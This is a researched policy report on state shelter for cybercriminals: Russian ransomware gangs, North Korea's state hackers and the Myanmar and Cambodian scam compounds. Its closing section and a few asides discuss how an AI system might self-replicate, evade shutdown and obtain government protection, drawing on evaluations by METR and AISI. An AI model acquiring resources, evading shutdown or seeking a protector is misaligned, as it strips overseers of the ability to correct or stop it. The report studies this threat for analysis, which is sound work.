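Better backups can explain a good part of the fall in payments. A company that can restore its own files doesn't need the gang's key, and many insurers now ask about backups before covering a client. Chainalysis credits police action, better handling of attacks and closer attention from regulators. Since May 2025, for example, Australia has required larger businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours of making it.

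The gangs also damaged their own business. ALPHV, one of the largest, shut down in early 2024 after cheating an affiliate out of his share of a ransom. LockBit had broken its promises to delete stolen data, and Coveware says its clients increasingly worry about what happens after they pay. This distrust alone could explain why so few victims now pay over stolen data.

The timing suggests that the sanctions on hosting firms were not a main cause of these declines. The decline Coveware reported began about six years before its 2025 report, around the time of the Evil Corp designation and long before the sanctions on Zservers and Aeza. The largest recent fall in Chainalysis's total came in 2024, the year police seized LockBit's servers and ALPHV collapsed. The July 2026 package is too recent to have affected any yearly figure.

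The case for sanctions is stronger for particular groups and firms. Evil Corp lost members and had to work under other people's names. Aeza had to move, and then its new British supplier came under sanctions too. Hackers have also become more suspicious of one another. Some ransomware operators now ask new affiliates for a deposit, for example $5,000, and many throw out anyone who is inactive for a month, partly for fear of informers. These precautions slow recruitment and cost money, but police infiltration and fraud among criminals probably contributed more to the distrust than sanctions did.

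Some evidence that sanctions may be working comes from the hackers themselves. In August 2024 a group called Hunters International announced that ransom payments had dropped sharply, and that attacks on critical infrastructure earned nothing if the authorities would not authorize a payment. It switched from encrypting files to stealing data, the kind of extortion for which Coveware's clients now pay least often. A gang's public explanation of its own troubles is not very reliable, but this one describes the effect that sanctions are supposed to have.

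However, sanctions may push hackers closer to the state. A hacker who can't travel or use a foreign bank depends more on whoever protects him at home and has less to lose by working for an intelligence service. Recorded Future makes a similar point about hackers named by Western police, who must either rely more on their protectors or split up. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The effect probably matters most for people like Yakubets and Kovalev, who already had protectors, and less for an affiliate no agency wants.

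A better test of the sanctions would compare victims who risk a fine for paying a sanctioned gang with similar victims in countries that have no such rule. If both groups had stopped paying at the same rate, the sanctions could hardly be the reason for the decline. The published figures don't allow this comparison, and most of them come from companies that sell security software, negotiation services or cryptocurrency tracing.

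Sanctions on Russian ransomware groups have probably been worth imposing, because they cost little and made life harder for some gangs and suppliers. They work best when governments also seize servers and quickly pursue firms that move. But backups, police operations and the gangs' own dishonesty seem to have done more to reduce the share of victims who pay, and gangs still took in more than $800 million in 2025. There is also little sign that sanctions persuaded Moscow to stop protecting anyone it valued. The closest case was Cryptex, where Russia made arrests a week after American sanctions, but Russian investigators had probably started long before.

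## North Korea's hackers in state service, 2009 to 2026

Sanctions can cut a Russian gang's income because victims who pay the gang risk a fine. That doesn't work against North Korea's most profitable hackers, who steal money directly instead of demanding payment. They also work for the government, so if Pyongyang agreed to a foreign request to arrest them, it would have to jail its own staff and give up the foreign currency they bring in.

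### How the state runs its hackers

Most of North Korea's skilled hackers belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency created in 2009. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments including the United States, Japan and South Korea, describes them in detail in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025).

According to the team, Moranbong University sends the bureau talented graduates, often from well-connected families. The bureau groups its hackers by task. Office 970 steals weapons technology, the 63 Research Center mostly spies on foreign officials and researchers, and the 110 Research Institute brings in most of the money. Kim Jong Un probably communicates directly with individual hacking units when an operation is important enough.

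Members of TraderTraitor, the 110 Research Institute's most capable group of thieves, steal as their job, whereas Maksim Yakubets of Evil Corp allegedly worked for the FSB on the side. The US Justice Department calls the group's hackers members of the North Korean military, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOJ Seizes $1.2B From Binance Theft, Disrupts FaceStealer* (2026). From January 2024 to September 2025, TraderTraitor stole about $2.58 billion in cryptocurrency, or 91 percent of the total that the monitoring team confidently attributed to North Korea.

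Much of what the team says about the chain of command comes from unpublished intelligence from its member governments, all of which oppose North Korea's weapons programme. North Korea denies the thefts, but the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for the chain of command, because private companies can also trace the cryptocurrency.

### From revenge to revenue

North Korea's best-known early attacks did a lot of damage but earned little money. In 2013 its hackers disrupted South Korean broadcasters and banks. In November 2014 hackers linked to Chosun Expo, the front company that employed Park Jin Hyok, broke into Sony Pictures and published its confidential files. US officials saw the attack as revenge for a satirical film about North Korea.

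By 2016 the purpose had changed to making money, and that year hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries, including computers in Britain's National Health Service. It caused enormous disruption but collected little in ransoms.

Around the same time, the bureau formed a team to steal cryptocurrency. The monitoring team links the change to North Korea's worsening economy, tighter sanctions, and the weak security of cryptocurrency companies. Cryptocurrency transfers are also harder to stop than bank transfers, because they usually go through within minutes and no bank can reverse them. The Bangladesh thieves got only a small part of what they tried to take because banks did not carry out all their orders.

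The theft from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, shows how the method works. Exchanges keep much of their customers' money in "cold" wallets, which stay offline except when someone moves funds, and several employees may have to approve each transfer. In February 2025 TraderTraitor attacked Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used for these approvals. A hacker probably posed as a recruiter and sent one of the company's developers a job test containing malicious code. The code let the hackers into the company's cloud account, where they altered the page shown to Bybit's staff. The staff thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but they were giving the hackers control of the wallet. Bybit lost nearly $1.5 billion. By September, according to the monitoring team, the thieves had turned all of it into ordinary money.

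In April 2026 North Korean hackers took $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). They took another $292 million from a similar platform, KelpDAO. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported that they were suspected of another theft in September.

On 29 October hackers robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had compromised an engineer through a fake job interview, then reached colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. About $6.36 billion left Binance, most of it in roughly 20 minutes, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

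The FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days later, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026). That evening President Donald Trump said that nobody yet knew whether North Korea was responsible, according to *FBI acuză oficial Coreea de Nord de furtul criptomonedelor de la Binance* (Deschide.md, 2026). He often boasts of his good relations with Kim.

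The table gives the yearly totals. The Chainalysis figures come from CoinGeek and from PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Estimated total stolen | Largest theft | Frozen or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion (monitoring team) or $1.34 billion (Chainalysis) | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | $62.5 million that the thieves gave back to Munchables, an online game |
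| 2025 | Just over $2 billion (Chainalysis) | Bybit, nearly $1.5 billion | None of the Bybit money, by the monitoring team's account |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion (TRM Labs) | Binance, about $6.3 billion | $2.7 billion frozen, of which Binance had $27.8 million back by early December |

The two totals for 2024 differ partly because the monitoring team counted only thefts it could attribute with high certainty. It put the 2024 total about 50 percent above 2023's, which would make the 2023 total roughly $800 million.

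These totals depend heavily on a few large thefts. Five account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that TRM Labs has counted since 2017. The Binance theft made 2026 by far the worst year on record, although North Korea had stolen $643 million in the first half of the year, down from about $1.7 billion in the same months of 2025. In July, before the Binance theft, an observer could reasonably have concluded from that drop that defences were improving.

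### Hospitals, ransomware gangs and false employees

Some North Korean hackers also extort money. In 2021 and 2022 members of Andariel, a group within Office 970, used ransomware called Maui against five American hospitals and medical providers. Staff lost access to patient records and had to cancel appointments. US prosecutors charged one of the hackers, Rim Jong Hyok, in July 2024. The same group also steals nuclear and aerospace secrets.

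North Korean hackers sometimes also use criminal gangs' services. The monitoring team describes collaboration with Russian-speaking cybercriminals, and in 2025 Microsoft reported that a North Korean group called Moonstone Sleet had used ransomware from the Qilin gang. A gang that rents out its tools may not know, or care, that an affiliate works for a government. A company that thinks it is paying a ransom to an ordinary criminal could therefore send money to a state under UN sanctions.

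North Korea also earns money from programmers who use forged documents and stolen identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies. People in the United States, Japan, Ukraine and elsewhere help them get hired and send the money home. The government takes most of their wages, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026), which relays a US Treasury announcement.

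Many parts of the government run such teams. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons operates a computer company with teams in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dandong, and the academy that develops missiles has sent programmers to Laos. These organizations can use the teams to get foreign currency without waiting for the central budget.

Some of the workers also steal from their employers. They carried out nine of the thefts on the monitoring team's list for 2024 but took only about $23 million, or 2 percent of that year's total. Their access may be more valuable than those sums indicate, since they increasingly cooperate with the bureau's hackers. Employers have trouble noticing the fraud because the programmer may be doing the job well.

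### Shelter in China and Russia

North Korea has sent IT workers to at least eight countries, whose governments could expel them. A 2017 UN resolution required every country to send home by December 2019 any North Koreans earning money on its territory. The monitoring team nevertheless found 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, far more than anywhere else.

The thieves also need people who will convert stolen cryptocurrency to cash. Many are Chinese brokers who trade privately rather than through an exchange. At least 15 Chinese banks handled money from the thefts or the IT work, though the team does not accuse them of knowing where it came from.

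China would have difficulty claiming ignorance. In 2024, some of the team's governments gave China most of the report's information about it, including the names of North Koreans and of Chinese citizens who helped them. China also has capable police, so inability would be a poor explanation for any failure to act. But the team does not say how Beijing responded to the information, and several of the team's members have their own quarrels with China. Some local officials may also be protecting brokers for their own reasons.

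No public document explains what China gets in return. The brokers earn fees, but Beijing probably cares more about keeping a poor, nuclear-armed neighbour stable. Arresting the workers would also mean a dispute with Pyongyang over money stolen mostly from foreigners.

Russia has a clearer motive. North Korea has sold it billions of dollars' worth of weapons for the war in Ukraine and planned to send it 40,000 labourers, including several groups of IT workers. Russia is itself under heavy sanctions and has little reason to enforce sanctions on a country that supplies it with weapons and workers.

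Russians also convert money for North Korea. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned Vitold Obertas, who had allegedly converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and at least $1.25 million in other currency for North Korean officials since January 2025. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026) adds that another Russian, Ilya Boykov, converted about $3.5 million for Alis, an already sanctioned Vladivostok company that is a front for North Korea's defence ministry.

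The defence ministry's teams in Vladivostok and Laos had previously been in Dubai. The monitoring team does not say why they moved. If the Emirates did push them out, they ended up with more welcoming hosts.

Unlike Russian criminals, North Korean hackers don't seem to get shelter in exchange for not attacking their host countries. In December 2024, one group targeted an employee of a Chinese investment company with fake meeting links, and another has spied on Russian officials since at least 2012. China and Russia seem to tolerate such attacks for the sake of their relations with the North Korean government.

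### Charges, sanctions and a veto

The UN Security Council put the Reconnaissance General Bureau on its sanctions list in 2016, so every country had to freeze the agency's assets. Two years later US prosecutors charged Park over the attack on Sony, the Bangladesh theft and WannaCry. Neither that case nor the later one against Rim has led to a known arrest. North Korean hackers rarely travel except on government business, and they usually go to countries that won't hand them over.

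Also in 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned two companies that employed North Korean IT workers, Yanbian Silverstar in China and its Russian sister company, Volasys Silver Star. In 2025, the monitoring team still named both as examples of front companies run by a department of the North Korean weapons industry. In February 2023, South Korea imposed its first sanctions over cryptocurrency theft and cyberattacks.

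The United States then targeted mixers, services that pool cryptocurrency from many users and pay it out to new addresses to hide its origin. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned two that North Korean hackers had used, Blender and Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash relied on programs on the Ethereum network that nobody, including their developers, could alter or switch off. Some of its users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these programs were not anyone's property and the Treasury had no power to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, a month after the Bybit theft. Even while in force, the sanctions could only deter law-abiding users and companies, because they could not stop the programs from running.

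The UN also lost its main investigators. Its Panel of Experts had reported on sanctions breaches since 2009 and had named many of the units and companies involved in hacking. In 2024 Russia vetoed renewal of the panel's mandate and China abstained, according to Particle News' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The panel disbanded that April, according to MLex's *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report* (2025). By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons in breach of the sanctions, so the panel would have had to investigate a permanent member of the Security Council, which employed it.

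The 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. Its first report, in May 2025, dealt with illegal military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, according to the UK government. Russia can't veto the team's work, but the team has no UN authority, and North Korea calls it illegal. China and Russia can also dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel they voted to create.

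The United States continued to add sanctions, targeting one network of IT workers in March 2026, then ten people and a Russia-based organization on 28 October. The October announcement described payments and earnings totaling about $8 million. The next day, hackers stole more than 700 times that amount from Binance. The comparison is a little unfair, since the sanctions were aimed at wages and money changers rather than TraderTraitor, but it shows how small the targets of new designations have become.

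### Why further sanctions deter so little

New sanctions can only take away what the target still has. By the end of 2017 the UN had banned most of North Korea's main exports and cut off much of its banking. Park probably had no foreign account or holiday abroad to lose, as a Russian hacker might.

Sanctions may make hacking more attractive. If a country can't sell coal or textiles legally, each stolen dollar is worth more to it, and it has less reason to worry about its reputation. The monitoring team says that tighter sanctions helped turn North Korea towards cryptocurrency theft. A government in that position has reason to consider almost any partner that can bring in money, which might one day include an AI system.

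The team estimates that North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than it had before the UN expanded the sanctions in 2016 and 2017. Thefts supplied about a third of this income, a smaller share than in 2023. The hackers stole more than they had the year before, but sales of weapons and other trade with Russia grew faster. Further American designations can do little to reduce either source while Russia is buying and Chinese brokers are willing to exchange the stolen funds.

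The growth in thefts doesn't prove that sanctions caused them or had no effect. There was far more cryptocurrency to steal in 2026 than in 2017, and North Korea might well have stolen it even without sanctions. The existing sanctions make the money harder to use, because the thieves have to pay brokers and hide purchases that another government could make openly. They also give other governments something to offer in negotiations, since North Korea would gain a great deal if they were lifted. These are reasons to keep the main sanctions, but they give little support to the idea that adding ten more names to the list would change the North Korean leadership's mind.

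### What still costs North Korea money

Freezing stolen money works better if it happens quickly. A company that issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the value of the dollar, can block any address that holds it. After the Binance theft, Tether, the largest issuer, froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Together with other freezes, this cut the thieves off from about $2.7 billion, or 43 percent of what they had taken.

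Returning frozen money to its owner takes much longer. By 12 November the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it. Binance also obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, because some companies will return money only if a court tells them to. The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) points out that such an order recovers nothing by itself. The first money came back in early December, when the issuer of another stablecoin moved $27.8 million from the hackers' wallet to Binance, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. That was less than half a percent of the loss, but North Korea loses the frozen money whether or not Binance recovers it.

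The hackers still kept about $3.6 billion that nobody had frozen, more than twice the amount stolen from Bybit. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who can block them, and the FBI saw the hackers converting most of what they had stolen into ether. TRM Labs found that they still held $2.4 billion in such assets a day after the theft. Next time they may avoid stablecoins or exchange them sooner, so freezing could recover less.

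Laundering is another weak point, as the theft from the online game Munchables showed. In March 2024 someone who was probably a North Korean developer on the game's team took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million. He then had trouble moving it from Blast, the small network on which the game ran. The official route had a 14-day waiting period. Private services were faster but moved at most 3 ether (about $11,000) at a time, and he had more than 17,000 ether. He cashed out $6,220. The next day, after talking to the network's founder, he returned the money.

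A delay and a transfer limit had achieved what years of sanctions had not. But these were IT workers with little experience of laundering. TraderTraitor's launderers used more than 20,000 wallets and made at least 65,000 transactions within a week of the Binance theft, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic, reported by Mint. Large exchanges also can't make every customer wait two weeks for a withdrawal, but they could delay unusually large transfers. A delay of a few hours might have saved Binance billions.

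Police can also take away the hackers' tools. In November 2026 the FBI seized cloud servers from a separate North Korean operation it calls FaceStealer, which had stolen more than $400 million in 18 months. Its hackers took over a victim's messaging accounts and invited the victim's contacts to fake video meetings, where they played recordings of people the contacts knew. They then claimed there was a technical fault and offered a "fix" that installed malware. The FBI recovered more than 900 secretly recorded webcam videos. The hackers can rent new servers within days, but the people in those videos can now warn their contacts.

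Exposing IT workers directly cuts the North Korean government's income, because the wages stop when the employer finds out, and it doesn't require China or Russia to arrest anyone. The monitoring team recommends checking remote applicants' identities and looking closely at any request to pay wages into an account in another name. But a worker who loses one job can apply for another under a new identity, and some already have access to company systems that is worth more than their wages. Employers therefore have to keep checking people after hiring them, including those who do good work.

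## Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, 2020 to 2026

In Myanmar and Cambodia, militia commanders and well-connected businessmen rent land and protection to gangs, most of them Chinese, that run online frauds. This is a form of co-optation, although much of the rent goes to individuals rather than to the state. North Korea, by contrast, employs its hackers, and Russia mostly leaves its own alone. The hosts in Myanmar and Cambodia also depend on their neighbours far more than Russia does, so foreign pressure has sometimes forced them to act.

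### How the compounds work

The gangs work from guarded compounds, many of them former casinos and hotels. When the COVID-19 pandemic emptied these buildings, criminal networks moved in and switched online gambling workers to fraud, according to *Compound crime* (2025), a study by the organized crime research group GI-TOC.

*Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), by a study group at the United States Institute of Peace, describes the best-known fraud, "pig butchering", step by step. A worker sends a message that looks like a wrong number and befriends whoever answers, sometimes over several months. The worker then recommends an investment app that the gang controls. The app shows large profits, so the victim keeps paying in until the money runs out.

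Many of the workers are victims too. Recruiters promise them ordinary jobs abroad, and managers then take their passports and lock them in. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office, includes the account of a Thai worker who had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Some sites are as large as towns. NPR (2026) visited an empty one in Cambodia that, according to the British government, could hold 20,000 workers.

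Nobody knows how many people the gangs hold. *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in 2023, cites estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia "may be held" and forced to commit fraud. OHCHR's 2026 report gives a figure of at least 300,000, but that counts the whole workforce, including managers and people who came willingly.

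The revenue estimates depend on these headcounts. USIP assumed that each worker brings in $350 a day, so 100,000 workers in Cambodia would earn the gangs about $12.8 billion a year. Its figures for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos add up to $39 billion, but it gives a total of $43.8 billion for the Mekong countries, and the UN office repeats that total. A 2023 UN estimate put the income in one unnamed Mekong country at $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion, according to The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023). The industry is clearly worth billions, but the more precise figures deserve little trust.

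### Who rents out the protection

In Myanmar, scam compounds often have militias as landlords. In 2006 the army offered to let ethnic armed groups run their own zones, and allow any illegal business there, if they joined it as "border guard forces". Saw Chit Thu led one such force in Karen State, on the Thai border. In 2017 She Zhijiang, a Chinese fugitive, began building a gambling city at Shwe Kokko, in this militia's territory. A company owned by the militia gave his firm land, security and the right to govern the site. According to USIP, a significant share of the profits from such places reportedly goes to the Myanmar military.

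In Cambodia, the landlords of scam compounds often belong to the ruling elite. Ly Yong Phat, a senator from the governing party, advertised his ownership of the O'Smach casino resort on his company's website, despite evidence of forced labour there. The United States sanctioned him in September 2024. Chen Zhi, founder of the Prince Group conglomerate, advised both Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen, according to DW. Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds* reports that he had donated more than $18 million to the government. American prosecutors allege that he and his executives also bribed officials to keep the police away. Anyone who can pay can get this kind of protection, and perhaps one day that will include an AI system.

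Ordinary police officers take smaller sums. Survivors told the UN office that they had seen managers pay officers inside the compounds, and that operators knew about raids in advance and hid the workers. One man said the police who took him out of a compound demanded $100 for the ride and another $100 for a phone call.

### China and the fall of Kokang

In 2020, when Shwe Kokko was still mainly a gambling project, Myanmar's elected government opened an investigation and persuaded China to disown the project publicly, while Thailand cut off the site's electricity and internet. The project had shut down by December. Two months later the army seized power, and Shwe Kokko reopened immediately. It soon became the region's largest centre for online fraud. Thai police arrested its developer, She Zhijiang, in 2022, but the compound kept running because a militia still protected it.

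Myanmar's new military government resisted Chinese pressure for longer. In 2023, as China reopened its borders after the pandemic, gangs captured and defrauded more Chinese citizens. Beijing told the generals to close the compounds along the Chinese border. According to USIP, the generals did nothing because they wanted to keep their share of the profits.

That September, China began arresting leaders of the armed groups on the border, including the deputy commander of the United Wa State Army. The army then quickly acted against the gangs in its territory, but the border guard force in nearby Kokang carried on as before. On 20 October, dozens of Chinese captives died in an incident at one of its compounds.

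A week later, rebel groups launched Operation 1027, an offensive against the junta in northern Myanmar, and promised to close the scam centres. China had influence over these groups but did not hold them back, and the rebels took all of Kokang. After China issued arrest warrants, the junta detained the Kokang bosses, who were its allies, and handed six of them over to China in early 2024, but it helped others escape. A court in Wenzhou, China, later sentenced 28 people over the Kokang scams.

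China succeeded partly because the junta had rebel rivals ready to take over the territory. Arrest warrants alone might have achieved little while the Kokang militia controlled its land and paid the generals. Once the rebels were winning, the bosses had much less to offer the junta, and shielding them would have worsened its quarrel with China. The rebels had their own reasons to fight, but China consented to their offensive because they promised to close the compounds.

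China mostly cares about its own citizens, though. USIP writes that Beijing has ignored lucrative crime in Cambodia and Laos when those countries' leaders supported China politically. Gangs in Cambodia also began to target more people who don't speak Chinese, probably to avoid the attention of Chinese police. Russian hackers spare Russian citizens for much the same reason, but the gangs in Cambodia were trying to placate China, their host's most powerful friend, rather than the host itself.

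### Power cuts and demolitions on the Thai border

Thailand could put pressure on the Karen State compounds because they got electricity, internet access and fuel from across the border, and it disrupted all three in 2025. In February some 7,000 people came out of the compounds in just over two weeks, though the cuts were part of a wider campaign. The gangs allegedly turned to Starlink, a satellite internet service, and searchers found dozens of its receivers in the area. Earlier cuts in 2020 had helped because Myanmar's government also wanted Shwe Kokko closed, but in 2025 the gangs still had armed protectors and could wait for new supplies.

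In late 2025 the junta and Karen armed groups raided KK Park, another notorious compound, and demolished buildings there. They then turned to Shwe Kokko, according to Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko* (2026). Inspectors checked more than 300 illegal structures and found scam operations in 77. The junta planned to demolish about two buildings a day, with the consent of the militias that controlled the town, but did not name the people who ran the operations. By July it claimed to have demolished 69 buildings. Residents dismissed the demolitions as theatre, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*.

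Western sanctions had little visible effect on Saw Chit Thu. The United States, Britain and Canada sanctioned leaders of his militia in 2023, and the United States sanctioned him and the militia, by then renamed the Karen National Army, in May 2025. Yet his troops were guarding a large new building site in the village where he was born, according to Karen News' *Buildings suspected of telecom scam use under construction in Hlaingbwe* (2026). Locals said Chinese managers were directing the work and that people from Shwe Kokko had already moved in. Saw Chit Thu collects rent from tenants on his own territory, so he can probably do without a foreign bank account.

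### Cambodia and the Prince Group

Earlier crackdowns in Cambodia had not got rid of the gangs. Hun Sen banned online gambling in 2019, apparently under Chinese pressure, but the compounds soon filled up again. In August 2022, buses took large numbers of workers out of the coastal city of Sihanoukville a week before police raided the buildings, and no compound owner faced charges.

Hun Manet began a new campaign against scam compounds with a directive on 16 July 2025 (Interaksyon, *Cambodia is vowing to ‘rid’ the country of scam compounds*, 2025). According to Franceschini and Li's *Crackdown in Cambodia, but scams live on* (2025), police made about 3,000 arrests that month but left the large operators alone.

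In October, US prosecutors charged Chen with fraud and money laundering conspiracies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. The charges remain allegations. Prosecutors also asked a court for ownership of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the US government already held. The same day, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen and the Prince Group. It is still unclear how and when the US government got the bitcoin, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*.

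Cambodia at first responded defensively, but in January 2026 it detained Chen and sent him to China, where police had been investigating the Prince Group since 2020. The transfer satisfied China, Cambodia's closest partner, and may also have spared Cambodia's leaders a New York trial that could have revealed whom Chen had paid.

Other tycoons fell too, and their compounds emptied quickly. At a casino complex in Kampot province, 6,000 to 7,000 people left after the authorities detained the alleged boss, Ly Kuong. The provincial police chief said his force of about 1,300 police and military police was too small to stop the workers from leaving, according to Business Today's *Cambodia seals 190 alleged scam centres in sweeping crackdown on fraud networks* (2026).

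It is hard to say which country's pressure mattered most. China and the United States were both demanding action. South Korea imposed its largest sanctions ever in November 2025, a few months after a young South Korean was found dead. Witnesses said a compound's operators had tortured the victim to death. In December, during a border conflict, Thailand bombed several Cambodian casino complexes that it called scam centres. CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines* notes that Thailand also alleged the Cambodian army was using the complexes, a claim that remains in dispute.

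The American action probably did more than most sanctions, because the seizure took a fortune from Chen and made him a liability to his friends in government. The timing supports this, since the summer raids, which came before the seizure, had spared the large operators. But Cambodia also had reason to fear China after what happened in Kokang, and it handed Chen over to China rather than the United States.

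By the end of October 2026, Cambodian authorities had raided 972 sites and deported 23,760 foreigners, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). They had also revoked 18 casino licences and frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts. These official figures don't always agree. Xinhua reports 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, while Báo Gia Lai's *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026) reports 5,778 a month earlier. The Vietnamese newspaper also reports that only 86 of the closed sites were large, and that the authorities had pursued just 15 officials and officers for helping the gangs.

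In August Cambodia claimed that it no longer hosted any compounds, according to Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). It has not published a full list of the sites it raided, so outsiders can't check. Two months earlier, The Vietnamese's *Cambodia Steps Up Crackdown on Scam Operations. Will That Be Enough?* (2026) reported Amnesty International's finding that the government had failed to dismantle most of the compounds. Julia Dickson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Miami Herald that the raids were mostly "quite performative", because someone was perhaps warning key people beforehand. Still, Cambodia has closed some very large compounds and handed over at least one man close to its leaders, which it had not done in earlier campaigns.

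### Where the gangs went

After the fall of Kokang, many gangs moved south to Karen State, and others went to Cambodia or Laos. Cambodia's scam industry, which had been losing ground to Myanmar's, revived.

The 2026 campaigns mostly pushed gangs shorter distances. In Cambodia, the gangs moved into flats, guesthouses and even cafés. In Karen State, Saw Chit Thu's militia rented vehicles and provided armed escorts for operators leaving Shwe Kokko, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The militia had protected these operators, and it moved them to new sites while the junta demolished their old buildings.

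In July the junta warned the leaders of another militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, to cut their ties with the gangs, and operators began leaving its compound at Kyaukkhet. Days after the warning, the junta raided the compound and arrested 777 people, 630 of them Chinese, according to MGR Online's *แก๊งสแกมเมอร์เร่งย้ายฐานจากชายแดนขยับลึกเข้าป่าหลบสายตา หลังรัฐบาลพม่ากดดันปราบปราม*. Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026) describes hundreds of labourers building new compounds day and night at another border crossing. MGR Online, a Thai news site, adds that some gangs have moved to cities under the junta's own control, including Yangon and Mandalay.

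Gangs have also spread as far as Africa and Latin America, where UN investigators reported centres, according to Africanews' *UN warns on global crime expansion* (2025). But 74 percent of known compounds were still in the Mekong region as of the UN office's 2026 report, which suggests that good protection is hard to find elsewhere.

Moving takes a gang time and money, and a flat can't hold thousands of captives, so the campaigns may have reduced the harm even where the same people are still at work. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the gangs' income since the compounds emptied, and earlier estimates of how many people worked in them look unreliable too. The Cambodian government estimated in the spring that 300,000 people had left the country in recent months, according to CNA's *Raids, stranded victims and new criminal tactics*. That is three times the UN's 2023 estimate of the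 number of people in Cambodia's scam operations, so either the UN's figure was far too low or many of those who left had nothing to do with fraud.

Russia is better able to act against its criminals than Myanmar or Cambodia, as its raids on REvil showed. Myanmar's junta doesn't control much of Karen State. Cambodia's police are sometimes outnumbered, though most experts believe the main problem is a lack of motivation, according to DW. The larger difference is how much each host depends on other countries. Thailand could switch off a compound's electricity, and China could let rebels overrun Kokang, but no foreign government could cut off St Petersburg's power or let rebels take the city. China might have some influence in Moscow, but Russian gangs mostly rob Western companies, and some now forbid attacks on Chinese ones, so Beijing has little reason to complain.

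## How the question of governments sheltering AI arose, 2023 to 2026

In March 2026 a report on autonomous hacking systems suggested that an AI system outside human control might one day obtain protection much as Myanmar's scam gangs do. Researchers had started in 2023 with the simpler question of whether an AI system could keep itself running without human help.

### Could an AI system survive on its own?

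The early tests came from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do without supervision. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) listed four things an AI system would have to do to replicate and adapt by itself: make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The list did not include finding a protector. They also left out escaping from the developer, because they wanted the tests to be useful even if someone had already stolen or leaked the weights.

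Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a web browser, and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest. In one of the hardest, an agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university password, but it researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that the tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would be able to.

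*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. A friendly government could help such agents most in evading shutdown.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then tested the necessary skills one at a time. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks. AISI continued to track performance on simplified replication tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are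 Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, AISI found that models were increasingly successful at obtaining computing power and passing identity checks in controlled settings.

But passing separate tests is easier than carrying out the whole process. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world.

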